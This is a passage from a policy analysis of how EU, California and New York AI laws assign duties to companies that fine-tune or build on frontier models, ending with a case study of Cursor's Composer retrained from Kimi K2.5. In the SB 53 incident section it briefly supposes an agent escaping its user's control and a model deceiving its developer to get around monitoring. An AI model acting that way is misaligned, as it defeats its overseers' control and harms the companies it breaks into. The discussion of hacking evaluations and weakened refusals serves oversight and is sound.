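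The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55. Another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, notes that the Omnibus doesn't suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. The Omnibus did remove the Commission's power to make a code of practice for these models generally valid across the EU. The European Union explained that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a company complies.

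The Omnibus also changed who supervises products. The AI Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. National authorities generally supervise the rest. The AI Office would usually supervise a Microsoft product built on MAI-Thinking-1, but a national authority would usually supervise the same product built on a GPT model. A national authority would also supervise a product like XBOW's agent, while the AI Office holds the developer's report on the underlying model.

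### Three ways to regulate the people who change models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to handle companies that fine-tune a model or build a scaffold around it. Governments could regulate those companies directly, require the original developers to reduce the risk from later changes, or add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness.

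If downstream companies were regulated directly, a regulator could act against whoever made the dangerous change, and well-meaning companies would know what was expected of them. But the regulator would have a large number of companies to oversee. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and the number of organizations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rose from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Small companies would find compliance expensive, and some would ignore the rules. A company may also be unaware that its fine-tuning has weakened a safeguard, or may lack the access needed to repair it.

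The original developers are fewer and richer than the companies that modify their models, and several already monitor customers, limit fine-tuning, test their models with scaffolds and leave a margin for later improvements. Regulating them would make the other developers do the same without bringing thousands of new companies under supervision. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with developers, alongside voluntary guidance for everyone, and adding duties for some downstream companies if these measures are not enough.

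They acknowledge the drawbacks. A regulator with power only over the developer can't stop a downstream company directly, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do training that it isn't allowed to do itself. A developer responsible for its customers' changes might also forbid harmless ones or store far more of those customers' conversations.

Tort law covers risks that no legislator thought of, but it works only after someone has suffered harm. The victim would then have to show that a particular company's carelessness caused the harm, which would be difficult if the evidence is inside a model the victim can't examine. For an attack that kills thousands, compensation would be a poor substitute for prevention, and few fine-tuning companies could pay it.

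For hosted models, the case for starting with the developer is convincing. The developer can refuse a fine-tuning request, test the result or close the account. It also has information that others need, because a company can't judge whether it has made a model more dangerous without knowing how dangerous the model was originally. Williams and colleagues note that regulating downstream modifiers may first require rules that give them access to the developer's documentation.

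The developer of an open-weight model has most of its influence before release. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties they propose for developers would be impractical for open models. The main remaining duty would be a worst-case study before release, like the one OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

The proposed trigger for regulating downstream companies is less convincing. Governments would watch for harm from modified models and act once they saw enough of it. That is sensible for fraud or fake images, where a government can learn from early cases, but with biological weapons the first clear case could be a catastrophe. Testing what modified models can do would give an earlier warning.

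If governments do regulate these companies, Williams and colleagues suggest checking whether the original model is already regulated. If it is, a company would have duties when it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk might have become unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. The company would have to register and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had added enough protection.

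This would produce quite different results from the Commission's test, assuming that each original model is under regulation:

| Change | Commission's one-third test | Test proposed by Williams and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone deliberately removes a model's refusals and publishes the result | Not a provider | Has duties |
| An insurer weakens the refusals by accident | Not a provider | No duties unless it knows or has reason to suspect a serious risk |
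| A vaccine company trains a model on a billion tokens of virology | Not a provider | Has duties if the developer warned against it or the model became much better at dangerous tasks |
| XBOW builds a hacking agent around GPT-5 | Not a provider | May have duties, because the agent is much better at hacking |
| A company retrains a model with 40% of the original compute | Provider | May have duties, because of the compute |

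The proposed test is much closer to the danger but harder to apply. A company can calculate its compute in an afternoon, while deciding whether a risk "could" be unacceptable takes expertise that most modifiers don't have. The word "knowingly" gives the insurer a reason not to send its model those 500 harmful requests before and after training, since a bad result might bring it under the rules. A regulator could fix this by requiring a basic check of the refusals after any fine-tuning, which would cost the insurer very little. That check would not stop people from publishing uncensored models anonymously, since they would have duties under the proposal but are unlikely to register.

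## California's frontier law and the proposals for a common hazard scale

Under EU law, a company that heavily retrains another company's model can take on duties for that model. California's law focuses on the companies that train the largest models and requires the richest of them to follow their own safety policies.

California's frontier law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026. New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

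### Which companies the laws cover

Both laws use the same three definitions, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the California act, and in the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026):

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
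- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before.

California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and reaching it would cost about $140 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. Revenue matters only for companies that pass the compute test, so a retailer with $100 billion in annual revenue that rents models from another company isn't a frontier developer. New York originally used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but the amendment switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

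| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Company that only deploys a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, including intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No, but it may report one as a member of the public |

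California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York gives it 72 hours from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states require a report within 24 hours. The main penalties apply only to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

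Many serious failures would not count as critical safety incidents. If an agent escaped its user's control, broke into a company and copied its files, the developer might not have to report it, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The same break-in could count if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring and the deception showed that catastrophic risk was materially higher.

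### Company thresholds with legal force

A large frontier developer must describe in its framework, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and its use of outside evaluators. Neither state sets its own thresholds, but both can penalize a company that breaks its published framework, so a threshold that began as a voluntary promise becomes enforceable.

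The company can still change the promise without anyone's approval, though it must publish and justify a material change within 30 days. It also has a reason to keep the promise vague. The attorney general can check whether a developer halted at the test score it committed to, but would find it very hard to prove a violation of a commitment to "appropriate" action. New York requires somewhat more than California, because a company's framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

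The states define the harm that these frameworks must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI wrote its compliance framework around this lower threshold of harm.

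For biology, California's definition does not refer to a novice or a baseline year. It excludes information only if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's model also provides it. Microsoft's baseline, by contrast, includes whatever open-weight models can already do.

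The cybersecurity part of the definition depends on whether a human oversees the attack. It would not cover a criminal who directed every step of an attack with a model's help, even if the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold. An attack on a hospital network by an agent like XBOW's, which a criminal had built and left to run overnight, would fit much better.

Such an agent combines a model with other software, and both laws exclude harm from that combination only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They also define "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or combine with software. A developer assessing catastrophic risk should therefore consider the agents its customers could foreseeably build, although neither law specifies how good a scaffold the developer must test.

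### Fine-tuning another company's model

Under SB 53, the compute behind a model includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads this as a cumulative total. On this reading, if the original model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a version that an insurer fine-tunes on its customer conversations is also a frontier model.

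That probably doesn't make the insurer a frontier developer. The definition covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to train it to meet the threshold. The insurer's project used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a four-millionth of the threshold.

The law could be read more broadly, though a court would most likely prefer the narrower reading. The definition of a developer refers to the rule for counting compute, which includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. If the insurer could be credited with the original developer's compute, anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model, however slightly, would become a frontier developer, and thousands of companies might have to publish reports. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which weighs against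 the broader reading.

The two readings, and the EU's one-third test, give different results for three projects:

| Original training | Added by a second company | Second company a frontier developer, narrow reading? | Broad reading? | Over the EU's one-third mark? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | No | Yes | No |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

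The middle project would cost about $42 million. The finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and counts as a frontier model. On the narrow reading, however, neither company is a frontier developer because neither used more than 10²⁶ operations on it, so nobody would have to publish an assessment or report an incident. In the EU, the second company would probably become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

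If the original developer fine-tunes its model on its own servers, it may have to produce a new report if the result is a "substantially modified version" of that model. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A customer that wants to know whether its virology training would prompt a new assessment has to check the developer's framework.

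New York copied the clause on fine-tuning, so the same uncertainty will exist there from January. California may resolve it sooner, because its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, taking into account how easily a company can tell that it is covered and whether outsiders can verify this. The California legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

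### What a deployer owes, and what it gets

SB 53 requires nothing of a company that only builds a product on someone else's model. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant this way, for example, doesn't have to test it for dangerous capabilities, publish anything or report incidents. The act's whistleblower protections cover only staff who handle the risks from such capabilities at frontier developers, so they don't extend to the bank's employees.

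The bank does get information under California's law, because a large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and the results when it releases a model. Anyone can read at least a summary, whereas under EU law a deployer has to argue that "capabilities and limitations" includes a rating. A developer can be penalized for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact the summaries to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

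New York's law is much the same. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's summary of the act before its final amendment, describes it as not regulating deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. Under the amended text, however, "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The act never defines "large frontier model". Since only large frontier developers have to file the statement, a deployer is probably not at risk, but a cautious one could check the state's published list to see whether its supplier has filed.

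The New York act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a catastrophe. If the laboratory assistant helped a novice make a weapon, the model's developer could blame the software firm that connected the databases. The act doesn't make that firm liable, so a victim suing it would have to rely on other law.

No federal law appears to have displaced either act by early December 2026, though Congress has considered it. A bipartisan House draft included a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In August, the White House completed a federal framework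 for testing models' hacking abilities, but the framework is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

Other state legislatures have moved in California's direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. These state laws place no duties on deployers, but if Congress overrode them, deployers could lose the published assessments unless the federal law also required their publication.

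### Whether companies should define the thresholds

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and relies on government to verify what they report. This approach is meant to gather evidence for later policy without locking in rules that may soon be outdated.

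The case for such a law grew stronger in its first year, as models exploited previously unknown flaws and got into outside databases without authorization. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They think decisions about how detailed frameworks must be and which companies to cover will shape the law for years. Some contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in those decisions, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, now at the California office that receives incident reports.

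Verification can establish whether a company followed its framework, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the threshold was set at the right level. A developer that set its biology threshold too high for any model to reach might still comply with SB 53, and a deployer would see only that the model was below the threshold. More detail would at least let the deployer find out what being below the threshold meant.

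Other groups want the government to write the thresholds. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others asked Congress to give the government, "not AI companies", the power to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to test whether the safeguards matched the risk.

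The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which seems very optimistic. Commenting on an earlier proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods and that building the necessary system would take years. It also warned that overriding state laws first could remove the old rules before the new ones worked.

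A common scale would still solve a problem for deployers. A company comparing models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google now has to work out how each developer defines the relevant actors, baselines and harms. If the government set the levels, the company could write "nothing above level 2" into a contract and know what the supplier had promised. If the supplier replaced the model, the company could tell from the new model's level whether it was more dangerous.

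### The comparison with biosafety

The proposal's hazard levels are modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. The nuclear categories apply to facilities and the biosafety levels apply to laboratory work, whereas the proposal would rank AI models.

Each of the four biosafety levels combines working practices, safety equipment and building features, from an open bench at level 1 to sealed cabinets or full-body suits at level 4. A separate classification sorts microbes into four risk groups by how serious a disease they cause and whether doctors can treat or prevent it. To choose a biosafety level, laboratories start with the microbe's risk group and then consider what their staff will do with the microbe.

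The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is in risk group 3 regardless of the work being done, but the biosafety level a laboratory needs can change. It can run some tests on a patient's sample at level 2, but needs level 3 to grow the bacterium, because cultures contain much more of it and handling them can release it into the air.

A developer's capability rating resembles a risk group. A deployer also needs something like a biosafety level, which would depend on the product. Four products built on one model, rated High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity, could need quite different precautions:

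| Product | What its users can do | Possible precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parcel help desk | Ask about deliveries | A filter for other subjects |
| Bank assistant | See their own records and take three fixed actions | Limits in the bank's software, and a filter for other subjects |
| Laboratory assistant | Ask open-ended biology questions and search scientific databases | Vetted users, logs, and a test of how much the databases add |
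| Penetration-testing agent | Attack networks for hours without supervision | Proof of the target's permission, isolated machines, and a test of the complete agent |

If a hazard scale based all its safeguards on the model, the parcel company might have to take the same precautions as the security company. That would be like requiring a clinic that tests one patient's sample to build a laboratory for growing tuberculosis. The opposite mistake would be to exempt every product built on a model from safeguards because the model has a low hazard level.

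The comparison also fails because a better-equipped laboratory doesn't make a bacterium more infectious, whereas a better scaffold can make a model much better at hacking. A deployer therefore has to reassess the model's ability as well as its containment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly treats the boundary of frontier AI as changing with tools, permissions and operating environments. Models also change faster than microbes. A deployer whose software always calls the supplier's latest model would need a new assessment after each update.

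Biosafety levels mostly guard against accidents. Separate US rules control who may have the most dangerous microbes, and a laboratory must register with the government before it can receive them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that AI policy has few comparable rules, since company frameworks and compute laws focus on what developers must do rather than on who downstream may obtain a dangerous capability. It proposes access tiers that could reuse the developers' existing thresholds and evaluations. OpenAI's vetting of cyber defenders is a private version of this idea.

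### Duties for everyone in the supply chain

The hazard-scale proposal would place its examiners only at the companies developing the most advanced models. Among downstream firms, it would impose direct duties mainly on defense contractors, which would have to disclose known risks, testing limitations and significant incidents to the government.

OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint goes further by proposing a duty to secure systems that covers inference providers, deployers and users as well as developers. It also calls for work on old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI argues that advanced AI gives defenders a temporary advantage, which they should use before attackers have the same tools. The blueprint cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

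OpenAI has an interest in sharing these duties, since a law that made customers responsible for security could reduce its share of the blame. But it makes sense to assign responsibility for each system to the company that controls it, because OpenAI can't fix the flaws in the bank's refund software.

A duty to secure a system doesn't settle who must assess what the finished product can help people do. Biosafety practice would suggest that the firm building the product should do this, starting from a hazard level that someone else has established. The parcel help desk's assessment might fit on a page. XBOW would need to test its whole agent, and retest it after switching models or adding a powerful new tool.

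## A coding model retrained from open weights: Cursor's Composer and Kimi

The large retraining projects in the EU and California examples were hypothetical, but Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has carried out a real one for its Composer line of coding models. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product at the end of November.

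### Who trained what

When Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

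Until users asked, customers had no easy way of knowing whose safety tests to look up. Cursor has since named the base model openly, including in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team considered three open models and chose Kimi K2.5 for its coding knowledge, how well it tracked many edits to a file and predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently it would run. They first trained it further on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents have. Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted these tasks, but Cursor did the training.

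Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, puts the company's own share of the compute at 85%. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2.

To apply the legal thresholds, we also need the number of operations. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained the underlying Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens and then continued with about 15 trillion more. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Cursor's stated shares then give these estimates:

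| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot's share of the compute | About 25% | 15% |
| Cursor's own training | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Cursor's training as a multiple of Moonshot's | 3 | 5.7 |

These figures are rough. They leave out Moonshot's reinforcement learning and are based on the assumption that Cursor's shares refer to operations rather than, say, hours of chip time.

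### What is known about Kimi's dangerous abilities

Moonshot's main results for Kimi K2.5 cover reasoning, coding, agentic tasks, images, video and computer use, but include no rating against a capability threshold. One test that Moonshot lists under coding, CyberGym, is relevant to hacking. It tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in real open-source software from a general description of the weakness. Kimi K2.5 scored 41.3, compared with 50.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

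Government evaluators have tested several of Kimi K2.5's relatives. In November 2025, CAISI, the US center that was formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 56.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |

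Kimi K2 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 on both hacking tests, and OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High. K2 Thinking was probably below High too, judging by the kind of comparison that Wallace and colleagues used for gpt-oss. Kimi K2.5 is newer and probably more capable, so this doesn't show whether it is also below High.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an upper limit for Kimi K2.5's hacking ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Kimi K2.5 was already available, so it was probably weaker. But CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, well beyond GPT-5's generation, so Kimi K2.5 could fall anywhere in a wide range.

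The results for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, are more worrying but less relevant because Composer doesn't use it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a planted attack route. On the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

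There is less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than US models did, and that the other Chinese models it tested did so even more often. Those models probably included Kimi K2.6, the successor to Composer's base model. CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result suggests that the models' refusals are weak, but does not show that any of these models could help a novice make a weapon.

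### What Cursor tested

Cursor reported large gains in coding:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's agent | Kimi K2.5 as reported by its developer | Composer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench, drawn from Cursor engineers' own work | 36.0 | | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, on command-line tasks | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, on fixing bugs | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Some of the improvement probably comes from Composer learning to use Cursor's agent. Kimi K2.5 scored eight points higher on the bug-fixing test in Moonshot's setup than in Cursor's, and Composer 2 barely improved on the higher score.

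Cursor also tested how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, responds to interruptions, and refrains from editing code when the user has only asked a question. The evaluation and results sections of its technical report contain no test of hacking, help with weapons, or refusal of harmful requests. The report is mainly about how to train a coding model, so Cursor may have run such tests and reasonably published the results elsewhere or kept them confidential. It did take some precautions during training, such as restricting the practice environments' internet access.

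A good coding score isn't evidence of dangerous ability by itself. In CAISI's results, Kimi K2 Thinking was much better than gpt-oss at software engineering but worse on Cybench, a hacking test. Claude Opus 4 slightly outscored GPT-5 at software engineering but was far behind it on Cybench. Composer's 25-point gain on CursorBench therefore doesn't show how much better it had become at breaking into networks.

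Still, there are good reasons to measure it. Cursor's training targets weaknesses like those that limited gpt-oss at hacking. It rewards the model for finishing long tasks with tools and teaches it to summarize its progress when its context window fills up, as ARTEMIS does. At the chip prices assumed earlier, Cursor's training of Composer 2 would cost about $24 million, far more than the attacker in the gpt-oss study could spend.

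Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score just by making it more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. An attacker could get much of that benefit from the original model by retrying and checking the results. But Cursor found that Composer 2 also became more likely to solve a task at least once in several attempts, and Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, suggests that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. If some of those also work for hacking, retrying with the original Kimi K2.5 would not have revealed them.

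Ordinary programming can resemble hacking closely enough to trigger safety filters. According to a footnote to Cursor's benchmark results, OpenAI's filters blocked five Terminal-Bench tasks when Cursor ran GPT-5.4 and three when it ran GPT-5.3-Codex. Cursor counted these as failures. It didn't report how Composer 2 did on the same tasks, although that comparison would have been an easy first check of what the model will do when a stricter supplier refuses.

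Composer is available only through Cursor's products and programming tools, so Cursor can monitor its use and block accounts. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 faces no such controls. The risk Composer adds therefore depends on how much better it is than Kimi at harmful work and how well Cursor's controls stop that work. Cursor's report gives no figures for either.

### Which rules apply

The four tests from the earlier cases give different answers:

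| Test | Would it apply to Composer? | What is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU one-third rule | Very likely | Which duties follow |
| California's definition of a frontier model | Probably not | The exact total compute |
| Microsoft's trigger for screening | Yes, if Microsoft had done the training | Whether a deeper assessment would follow |
| OpenAI's presumption that a fine-tuned model needs no new safeguards | Not for cybersecurity | Whether Kimi K2.5 was below High to begin with |

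The EU rule compares Cursor's training compute with Moonshot's and sets the threshold at one third. Cursor used about three times Moonshot's compute for Composer 2, or nine times the threshold. Even a large error in Robinson's estimate that the base model accounts for "about a quarter" of the total compute wouldn't change the result, because Cursor's share would have to be below 25%, rather than about 75%, to fall under the threshold. If Cursor sells Composer in the EU, it is therefore very likely the provider of a new model. Cursor could argue that a model specialized for coding isn't general-purpose, but that would be difficult because Composer also searches the web, answers questions and writes plans.

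It is harder to say which duties Cursor has. Kimi K2.5 appears to have taken less than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the law doesn't presume that it has systemic risk, and the Commission asks little of companies that modify such models. Yet Cursor's own training seems to have exceeded 10²⁵ operations, not counting Moonshot's. It would be strange if a company could use that much compute on a model and only have to document its changes. The law is more naturally read as presuming that Composer 2 itself has systemic risk, which would require Cursor to notify the Commission and evaluate the model. The combined total would be below 10²⁵ only if Cursor's share of it were less than about 42%. Cursor could also try to persuade the Commission that Composer isn't among the most advanced models.

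If Cursor does have these duties, it would send its detailed test results to the EU's AI Office. Customers could not infer that no such results exist just because a technical report omits them.

California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover either model. Both totals are well below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't matter here whether the law counts the original developer's compute toward the total for a company that fine-tunes the model. Composer 2.5 would reach the threshold only if training Kimi K2.5 had taken about 2.6 times as much compute as estimated. The same model could therefore be subject to the EU's heaviest duties for AI models but to none under SB 53.

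That is likely to change with the next model. Cursor says it is training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total compute. If that means ten times the compute used for Composer 2.5, the new model would take nearly 4 × 10²⁶ operations. There would be no original developer's compute to consider, and SpaceX's revenue would easily qualify the developer as a large one, subject to the full set of duties under SB 53.

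Microsoft's policy binds only Microsoft, but if Microsoft had done the same training, it would have had to screen the model, because the project used far more than a third of the original compute. The screening would also suit Composer unusually well. Two of the six general abilities it covers are software engineering and unsupervised tool use, and Cursor trained Composer for both. Composer 2 scored only a few points below GPT-5.4 on two of Cursor's three coding tests, so Microsoft would probably have gone on to test for dangerous capabilities, although its cutoff for doing so isn't public.

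OpenAI's presumption applies only if the original model was below High, and Moonshot's results don't establish that Kimi K2.5 was. A customer could use an outside evaluation of Kimi K2.5 instead, but that wouldn't be enough for cybersecurity, because Cursor's own scores give reason to suspect that retraining made the model more capable.

For biology, it is much more reasonable to assume that Composer can do roughly what Kimi K2.5 can. Cursor trained it mostly on code, and learning to fix a web application is unlikely to teach a model why a virus culture failed. But Cursor also rewarded the model for completing programmers' requests, which may have made it less likely to refuse harmful ones, as happened in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. The insurer's before-and-after check would show whether it did.

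Even a thorough assessment in March would have covered only one version of Composer. Cursor now also trains the model on its interactions with users and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. Each update uses too little compute to trigger a new assessment under a rule like the EU's, but many updates together could change what the model can do. Cursor already has a system that automatically runs coding tests on new checkpoints during training, and could add a small set of hacking tasks to it.
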